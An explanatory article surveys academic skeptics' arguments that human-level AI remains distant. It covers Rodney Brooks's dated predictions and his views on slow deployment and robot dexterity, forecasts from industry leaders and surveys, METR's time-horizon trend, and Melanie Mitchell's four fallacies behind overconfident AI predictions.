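# Academic skeptics' arguments that human-level AI remains distant: Rodney Brooks, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus

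## The forecasts the skeptics dispute

Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Leaders of several AI companies expect it before 2030, and a few have said it is already here. The academics Rodney Brooks, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus have argued for years that it is further off than the companies say.

Brooks is a roboticist and an emeritus professor at MIT, where he ran the AI laboratory. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and machines form concepts and analogies. She has spent her career in universities and research institutes. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber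 bought in 2016, and then co-founded Robust.AI with Brooks.

### The terms

The AI industry usually calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. There is no agreed test for it, and the term has drifted from its technical origins, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). People also disagree about whether AGI must include physical skills, such as doing laundry and plumbing, and forecasters who leave these out are predicting something easier to achieve.

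The systems behind the optimism are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and computation without changing its basic design.

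Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, and the model has to work out the goal. A benchmark score depends on the set-up as well as the model. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

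### Who expects it, and when

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

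Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives his earliest date for an easier target, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Together, those estimates put full AGI in the early 2030s. Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts for roughly the same target therefore seem to be a few years apart.

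Because company leaders raise money on forecasts like these, there is reason to survey researchers more widely. The survey usually cited is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier.

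The 2047 date is for "every task", which includes physical work, so the researchers were forecasting something harder than Hassabis or Legg were. The survey's 50% date for when machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so the gap suggests that the wording strongly affects the answers. The researchers also replied in autumn 2023, several generations of models ago. Forecasters in general have since expected slower progress than occurred, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A smaller survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 covered the route to AGI instead of the date, and about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely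 to produce it.

### The argument from the trend

The best case for human-level AI arriving soon rests partly on what AI has already done, rather than on anyone's authority. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had stood unproved for 167 years. Proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes appeared within the same ten days. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. But a single feat does not show how fast AI is improving. To measure that, most people turn to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

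METR measures a model by its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The recipe is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful human times as the task's length. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

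$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

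In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR put the horizon of the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. (Some press accounts are more generous: Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a figure of about a work week.)

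METR needed the harder tasks because, as it had warned, its old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimates were also noisy. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought that much too low. The November figure was quite close to the January guess, though it came from the new tasks, which are not strictly comparable.

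### One extrapolation

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass a working month in September 2027 and a working year, about 2,000 hours, in October 2028. A working year is 74 times longer than 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or a little over 22 months. An AI that could finish half of the projects that take an expert a year would strike many people as human-level, at least for desk work, and the October 2028 date falls inside Hassabis's window. This inference has made the chart famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the implication, often stated outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

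The calculation needs two assumptions: that the trend continues, and that the test tasks represent real work.

The trend in METR's time horizons holds up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but growth is so fast that an error of this size shifts the date a given horizon is reached by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) points out that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly as hard as each other, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5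 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, but this doesn't account for the gains since 2025, which are on tasks longer than that range.

None of this shows that the trend will last. METR sees no slowdown in the data, but the first half of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and the fit doesn't model what drives the trend, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

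Progress may also accelerate because AI now helps to build AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

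The assumption about real work is more doubtful. Unlike most jobs, METR's standard tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, and compares the horizon to what a new hire with no background in the project could manage. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so models are likely to do better on tasks like these than on most real work.

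Tests of messier work have given similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

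In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those implied by OpenAI's figures for its own internal work, and 41 times longer than those implied by Google's. The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours. METR's figure is 27 hours, about nine times longer.

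The table shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours under different assumptions. The last row uses Naam's factor of 33, which is only approximate here because he calculated it for a different success rate.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's figure) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 12 hours (METR's figure too high by 2.3 times) | February 2029 | March 2031 |
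| 49 minutes (real work, by Naam's factor) | April 2030 | June 2033 |

Every date in the table falls before 2034. A large gap between tests and real work delays these dates by only a few years if the gap stays the same size. Anyone who thinks desk work is safe for decades must believe that growth will slow sharply, that the gap will keep widening, or that some abilities don't follow this curve. Naam argues that the gap is widening, but the evidence is limited to four months of OpenAI's data, from June to October 2026.

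### What "distant" means

Brooks has kept a public list of dated predictions since January 2018. He labels each one NET ("no earlier than" a year), BY ("by" a year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he takes to mean not before 2050). He gives the NIML label to the abilities on the list that come closest to a human mind. Because he also considers physical skill and slow deployment, a software horizon of 2,000 hours would not settle the question for him.

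Mitchell argues that people who give dates for AGI rely on mistaken assumptions about intelligence, the same ones that contributed to earlier booms and slumps in AI. She offers no date of her own. If AGI arrived in 2028, that would count against her caution, but it would not show that the forecasters had reasoned well.

Marcus makes two separate claims. He denies that AGI will come in the next few years, and has bet money on it. He also denies that pure scaling, meaning scaling with no new kind of mechanism, will ever produce it. If a company reached AGI in 2028 by combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, Marcus would have been wrong about the date but right that AGI needed more than pure scaling.

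## Rodney Brooks: dated predictions and slow deployment

On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) put dates on several dozen events in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He began the list because he thought that people who make wild predictions about AI face no consequences for being wrong. He promised to score his predictions every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. His labels are NET (no earlier than), BY and NIML (not before 2050), and some entries have both a NET and a BY date to give a range.

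Brooks bases his dates on a rule of thumb about how much of a technology already exists. If nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, he considers it a long, long way off, and if there are only prototypes, still a long way off. If most of it is already in use at scale, it may arrive fairly soon, provided people want it. Even this rule can be too optimistic. It would have led him to expect IPv6, a newer internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996, to be universal by about 2010. At the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type. In 2018 he guessed that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical skill, but admitted that he had made the number up.

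Each January, Brooks marks the dates that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he stopped using the long tables because few dates were left in the near future (Brooks, 2026). He also judged seven predictions before their dates came due. That left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and he will keep reporting each January.

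### The AI and robotics predictions

| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Accurate: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
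| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Accurate, called early |
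| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | NIML | Open |

The "next big thing" is the most debatable point he awards himself. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. LLMs are also a kind of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), so strictly speaking they aren't "beyond" it. But he had told a commenter in 2018 that deep learning would not go away and that he meant a new "poster child" for AI, which LLMs certainly are. He had also predicted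 that the key ideas would already be in print, and the paper behind LLMs had come out in June 2017.

Brooks's prediction about a conversational agent is a clear miss. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT half the credit because it didn't fall into recognisable patterns but remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he still thought that a coherent agent would need some form of episodic memory, and probably a model that keeps updating itself. He predicted deployment in 2025, not "no earlier than" (NET) 2025, so the prediction could fail if deployment came late.

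*Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which Brooks published in 2025, added a second set of predictions that runs to 1 January 2036. He expects the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He thinks LLMs will need to explain which data led to which output, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that constrain them. The humanoid prediction is reasonably easy to check, but the one about LLMs has no number or test, and it is hard to imagine an outcome in 2036 that would plainly refute it.

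### What a NET date can get wrong

Under Brooks's own scoring rule, a prediction of NET ("no earlier than") 2019 counts as accurate if the event did not happen before 2019. A NET prediction therefore fails only if the event happens early, and it can't be wrong about something that never happens. A forecaster who had written NET 2040 beside every robot on his list would have no errors on them so far. Brooks scored his NIML ("not in my lifetime") prediction for the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes, as correct when the last company working on it closed, 26 years before the prediction's end date.

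Brooks doesn't always treat these dates as lower bounds. In July 2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one, although a late arrival can't make a "no earlier than" date wrong. He now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them as not wrong in the 2030s. If he means the dates as rough guesses about arrival, as he sometimes seems to, then he has been too optimistic about robots, as he acknowledges.

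Brooks's "no earlier than" format is defensible because it is the natural way to disagree with executives who were naming much earlier dates. He was right to disagree about self-driving cars. He keeps a chart of 20 industry predictions about them from around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

Brooks still scores his own predictions. In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader suggested that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party forecasting site such as Metaculus. An outside judge would also want clearer definitions. In 2018, Brooks's only comment on the mouse entry was that explaining it would take a whole new blog post.

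A larger problem for anyone using the list as evidence about human-level AI is that it has no entry for mathematics or for writing software. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that result has no bearing on any of his scores.

### The driverless taxi

Brooks gave a date of NET (no earlier than) 2032 for a driverless taxi service in a major US city that would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even if only within a limited area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early (Brooks, 2025). He created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking his prediction as too pessimistic. The category covers cases where a company seems to have delivered what he said would take much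 longer, but people behind the scenes are doing part of the work.

Waymo relies on three groups of human workers, according to Brooks. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff send instructions to the cars, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, but don't steer or brake them. Gig workers earn around $20 to shut a door that a passenger left open. These workers matter to Brooks because the economic point of a driverless taxi was to stop paying a driver, and paying them reduces the saving. Relying on remote staff also caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars requested human confirmation at once that replies fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

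The objection is that Brooks changed his criteria after making the prediction. The 2018 entry does not mention remote staff, and his comment beside it compares the service only to what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. Another reader in the *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* discussion complained that the standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would satisfy it. Brooks had reported that remote staff intervene every mile or two. The reader had heard it was about every hundred miles, and doubted that even one intervention per thousand miles would change Brooks's mind. Brooks has called the intervention rate the key metric for the industry, but he has never said what rate would count as driverless.

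Brooks has also scored his predictions inconsistently. Another entry predicts driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote operators for that entry, and scored it in his own favour ahead of the date. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 entry, which would probably be fairest, he would have to mark it wrong by eight years.

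His 2018 post contains two better defences than the argument about remote staff. First, he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were about viable, sustainable businesses. Waymo's annualised revenue was about $350 million at the end of 2025, after spending that he estimates at more than $10 billion. Second, the entry required arbitrary drop-off points. In August 2026 he reported that a Waymo had just failed to take him to his own house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

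Brooks's prediction about the 50 cities looks likely to hold. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and promised five more in 2026, which Brooks expected it to deliver. To reach 50, it would then need to add another 40 in 2027. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, but its fleet is growing quickly. One estimate put 800 Waymos in San Francisco in August 2025, and a year later the company had permission to run about 4,000 there.

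### Why he thinks forecasters overshoot

Brooks (2017) blames over-confident forecasts on seven "deadly sins". People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They imagine future machines as magic without limits. They mistake performance for competence, and they read too much into words like "learn" and "understand", a complaint Mitchell shares. They assume exponential growth will continue, picture one new machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, and forget how slowly businesses replace what they have.

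Brooks illustrates the difference between performance and competence with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the picture can presumably also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions. Good performance is therefore evidence of wider competence in a person, but not in a machine. Today's LLMs answer such questions easily, but the warning has held up better than the example, since the models that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index still fall short of the standard the group expects of its own employees.

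Brooks's example of a false exponential is the iPod. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, and that amount doubled every year to reach 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given roughly 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPod that year had 128, because customers stopped wanting more storage once the device could hold their whole music collection. Exponentials can also run into a physical limit, or may never have been exponentials at all. Brooks put AI in the last group because he saw deep learning as an isolated event after thirty years of work, with no law to predict when the next one will come. METR's time horizons challenge this view because they have doubled many more times than the iPod's storage did. However, nobody has a good model of what drives them, so they do not provide such a law.

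In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, offered a more general explanation. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Then comes a gold rush, with a major new tweak every six months or so. Neural networks took about sixty years to get from the first mathematical neurons in 1943 to something useful, by his reckoning, and researchers declared them dead many times on the way. (His own dates suggest nearer seventy: he has deep learning overtaking older methods of image recognition in 2012.)

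Hype spreads much faster than deployment. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on the buses was for agents.

Deployment at scale is also slow. Software typically takes 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing to make. Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first watched a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and 39 years later driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in the US. A technology needs more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape the whole economy. On this account, a forecaster who sees models improve every few months is wrong to expect the economy to change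 at the same pace.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as everyone in his examples had, and wished to live at a special moment, like a believer who expects the Second Coming. That may be true of some enthusiasts, but it doesn't answer the factual question of whether people adopt new software faster than they did in 1991, and Brooks offered no figures.

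### Software since January 2025

The figures for LLMs don't fit a 20-year rule very well. ChatGPT reached the public at the end of 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI. Brooks could reply that the slow part, in his account, is rebuilding a business around a chatbot rather than opening one. Revenue is harder for him to explain. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd published a count covering 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd found that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

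Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Todd was more bullish than most and still predicted only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September. So over this period the group that Brooks warns people about was not the one that got it most wrong. (Todd's forecasts were about software and money, not robots.)

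Brooks has also made forecasts outside his tables. In January 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* in the *Los Angeles Times* quoted his warning that another AI winter, a slump in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". He hedged the warning with "may", but no such slump has happened.

A year later Brooks wrote that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs, though he allowed that people's tasks might shift. Taken literally, this has held up so far, since companies still employ programmers and people set the agenda for the mathematical results of November 2026. But the tasks have shifted greatly in under two years. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. In 2017 Brooks had written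 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By January 2026 he acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, but called it a narrow field.

LLMs have been in wide use for about four years, which is too short a time to test his 50-year claim about the economy.

### Robot hands and the sense of touch

Brooks's arguments are strongest on humanoid robots, which he has built since 1992. He also has a commercial interest, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take most human jobs within two years.

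In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says that humanoid robot companies plan to repeat what worked for speech and language, which was to collect a great deal of data and let a neural network work out the rest. Figure and Tesla are training their robots on video of people doing chores. Other groups have a person steer the robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, then train a network to copy the motions. The robot doesn't learn much about force either way. The person at the controls usually can't feel how hard the robot is pushing and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, though that is enough for folding towels.

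Brooks argues that the earlier successes depended on engineers choosing the right input. In speech recognition, engineers first cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands, instead of having the system learn from the raw recording. They used methods that telephone companies had developed to preserve what listeners need to understand speech. For hands, the equivalent would have to include touch. As Robotics and Automation News (2025) summarises the argument, human dexterity relies on dense touch sensors in the fingertips and on feedback about force and position from the whole body. Video captures neither, so more of it would not help. Brooks says that this kind of training reduces robots to "apps with legs and arms". His claim about hands is narrower than embodied cognition, the view that thinking itself depends on having a body.

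In the same scorecard, Brooks listed twelve things one must believe to accept what many humanoid companies promise, including that robots that have done no practical work will soon do everything. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, answered him point by point. Agility's robot Digit had moved more than 140,000 storage boxes under a paid contract. It could get up after a fall and recharge itself, and it had worked without remote control in front of live audiences. Several of Brooks's twelve points are therefore not true of the whole industry. But Hurst agreed with him about the hard parts. He knew of no robot hand that was physically capable of human-like dexterity, and he thought humanoids were a decade or more from entering homes. Digit also has to stop and sit down before a person can touch it.

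The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that robots from several companies have built boxes and folded clothes using a single trained network. But it says such robots are still far from reliably doing tasks that take many steps and depend on force, such as cooking dinner or changing a light switch.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, has suggested fifteen tests that any eight-year-old could pass. In one, a humanoid has to hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

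## Melanie Mitchell: four fallacies behind overconfident predictions

Holson's tests are easy for an eight-year-old and hard for a robot. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues that forecasters often overlook mismatches of this kind, and she counts the oversight among four fallacies that she thinks lead people to make overconfident, optimistic predictions about AI. The fallacies are well known in the field, but she thinks experts still commit them, as do journalists and the public.

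### Booms and slumps

AI went through two cycles of boom and winter before the present boom. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a computer based on the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems. Official reviews in Britain and the US in 1973 were extremely negative, and funding fell sharply.

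The second boom, in the early 1980s, was largely about expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that the rules left out. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

The present boom began around 2010 with deep learning. In 2021 Mitchell thought the cycle would probably continue, because she saw that deep learning shared a weakness with earlier methods. Deep-learning systems are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical patterns that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail when conditions change. One network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a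 ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

Past failures are evidence about a new method only if it shares their causes. Two AI winters are also a small sample, and one of the failures was later reversed. The neural networks of the 1980s could not handle complex problems until larger datasets and faster chips became available, so anyone extrapolating from 1990 would have dismissed the method that eventually worked. Mitchell's history also leaves out forecasts that were too cautious. She treats surveys from 2016 and 2018, in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040–2060, as part of the new optimism, but those dates now look conservative compared with most forecasts.

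No third winter has arrived in the five years since. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), Mitchell recalled that the military used to pay for most AI research in the US. AI companies now have large revenues of their own, though investors could still lose patience. Still, researchers' confidence has been poor evidence in the past that human-level AI is close.

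### Narrow successes and general intelligence

Commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as the first step of an AI revolution, and later described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. It assumes that AI research is moving along a continuum that ends in general intelligence, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both think that the unexpected obstacle to general intelligence is common sense.

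Deep Blue is a good example, since it could play chess and do nothing else. GPT-3 has turned out to be a poor example, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on its successors, and networks of the same general kind now write software, summarise books and work on mathematics. Whether a narrow success leads to broader ability therefore depends on the method. If a method improves on many unrelated tasks at once, as LLMs have, that is a reason to think it does.

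It isn't a reason to think that progress will continue all the way to human-level AI. The same doubt applies to METR's time horizons, though they measure progress much better than a single win at chess does.

### Easy things and hard things

The second fallacy is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines, and what people find hard will be hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily reach adult performance on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. His explanation for this, now called Moravec's paradox, was that sensing and moving evolved over a billion years and we are unaware of how much work our brains do on them, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent addition.

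Mitchell finds the fallacy in a 2016 article by the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. She also objects to DeepMind researchers calling the board game Go one of the most challenging domains. Go is challenging for people, but a machine that wins at it is not necessarily close to managing everything people find easier.

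Mitchell listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, so the AI proofs of 2026 do not clearly refute her. They fit her claim imperfectly, though, because a new proof takes more than the fast, exact calculation that computers have always been good at.

Mitchell listed conversation among the things that are hard for AI, and ChatGPT appeared less than two years later. In her June 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, she grants that AI can converse on seemingly any topic. Moravec's explanation fits this better than her list does, because language evolved more recently than sight and movement. The supply of data may matter just as much, since people have recorded an enormous amount of conversation and very little about what their fingertips feel.

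Mitchell's other hard case was charades, an example she took from Marcus. The game requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, all of which she considered far beyond AI in 2021. LLMs now have the language skills, but neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to mime a clue or interpret another player's gestures, so high scores on them don't show whether AI can play charades.

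### Names borrowed from human skills

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts did. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

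The practice is still common. An IBM executive said the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, talked about when it "thought" it would win. In a 2025 book review, Mitchell made the same complaint about "know" and "understand", pointing out that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive.

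Benchmarks have the same problem, because researchers name them after skills such as reading comprehension. Once a model outscores people (usually paid online workers), the press reports that computers read better than humans. Mitchell argues that a high score doesn't show that a model has the skill in the benchmark's name, because the test may cover only a limited version of that skill and may allow shortcuts. For example, ARC-AGI has AGI in its name, but its organisers say that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

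Mitchell argues that these words mislead the public and can unconsciously influence experts too, though an engineer might call them harmless shorthand. But renaming the loop G0034 doesn't settle what it can do, and names that understate a system's abilities can also mislead. Early critics dismissed LLMs as "autocomplete on steroids", and nobody who took that literally would have expected them to help prove theorems.

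### Intelligence and the body

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer could have it without a body. One of Mitchell's examples is the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks of the time had only billions, but that "the hardware people will fix that". She rejects the idea that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would need only the right software to match it.

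Her alternative is embodied cognition, the view that our concepts depend on our bodies. Many cognitive scientists hold this view because the brain structures that control thinking have rich links to those that control sensing and moving, and because everyday language describes abstract things in physical terms, as when someone "grasps" an idea.

This is evidence about how people think, and other kinds of intelligence might work differently. Mitchell acknowledges that LLMs have learned a great deal about the physical world from text, despite having no bodies. Her position had softened by March 2026, when she told Riley that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one made learning more efficient. In her essay three months later, she leaned back towards her older view, giving our bodies, our curiosity and our concern for the consequences of our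 actions as reasons why training on language alone won't suffice.

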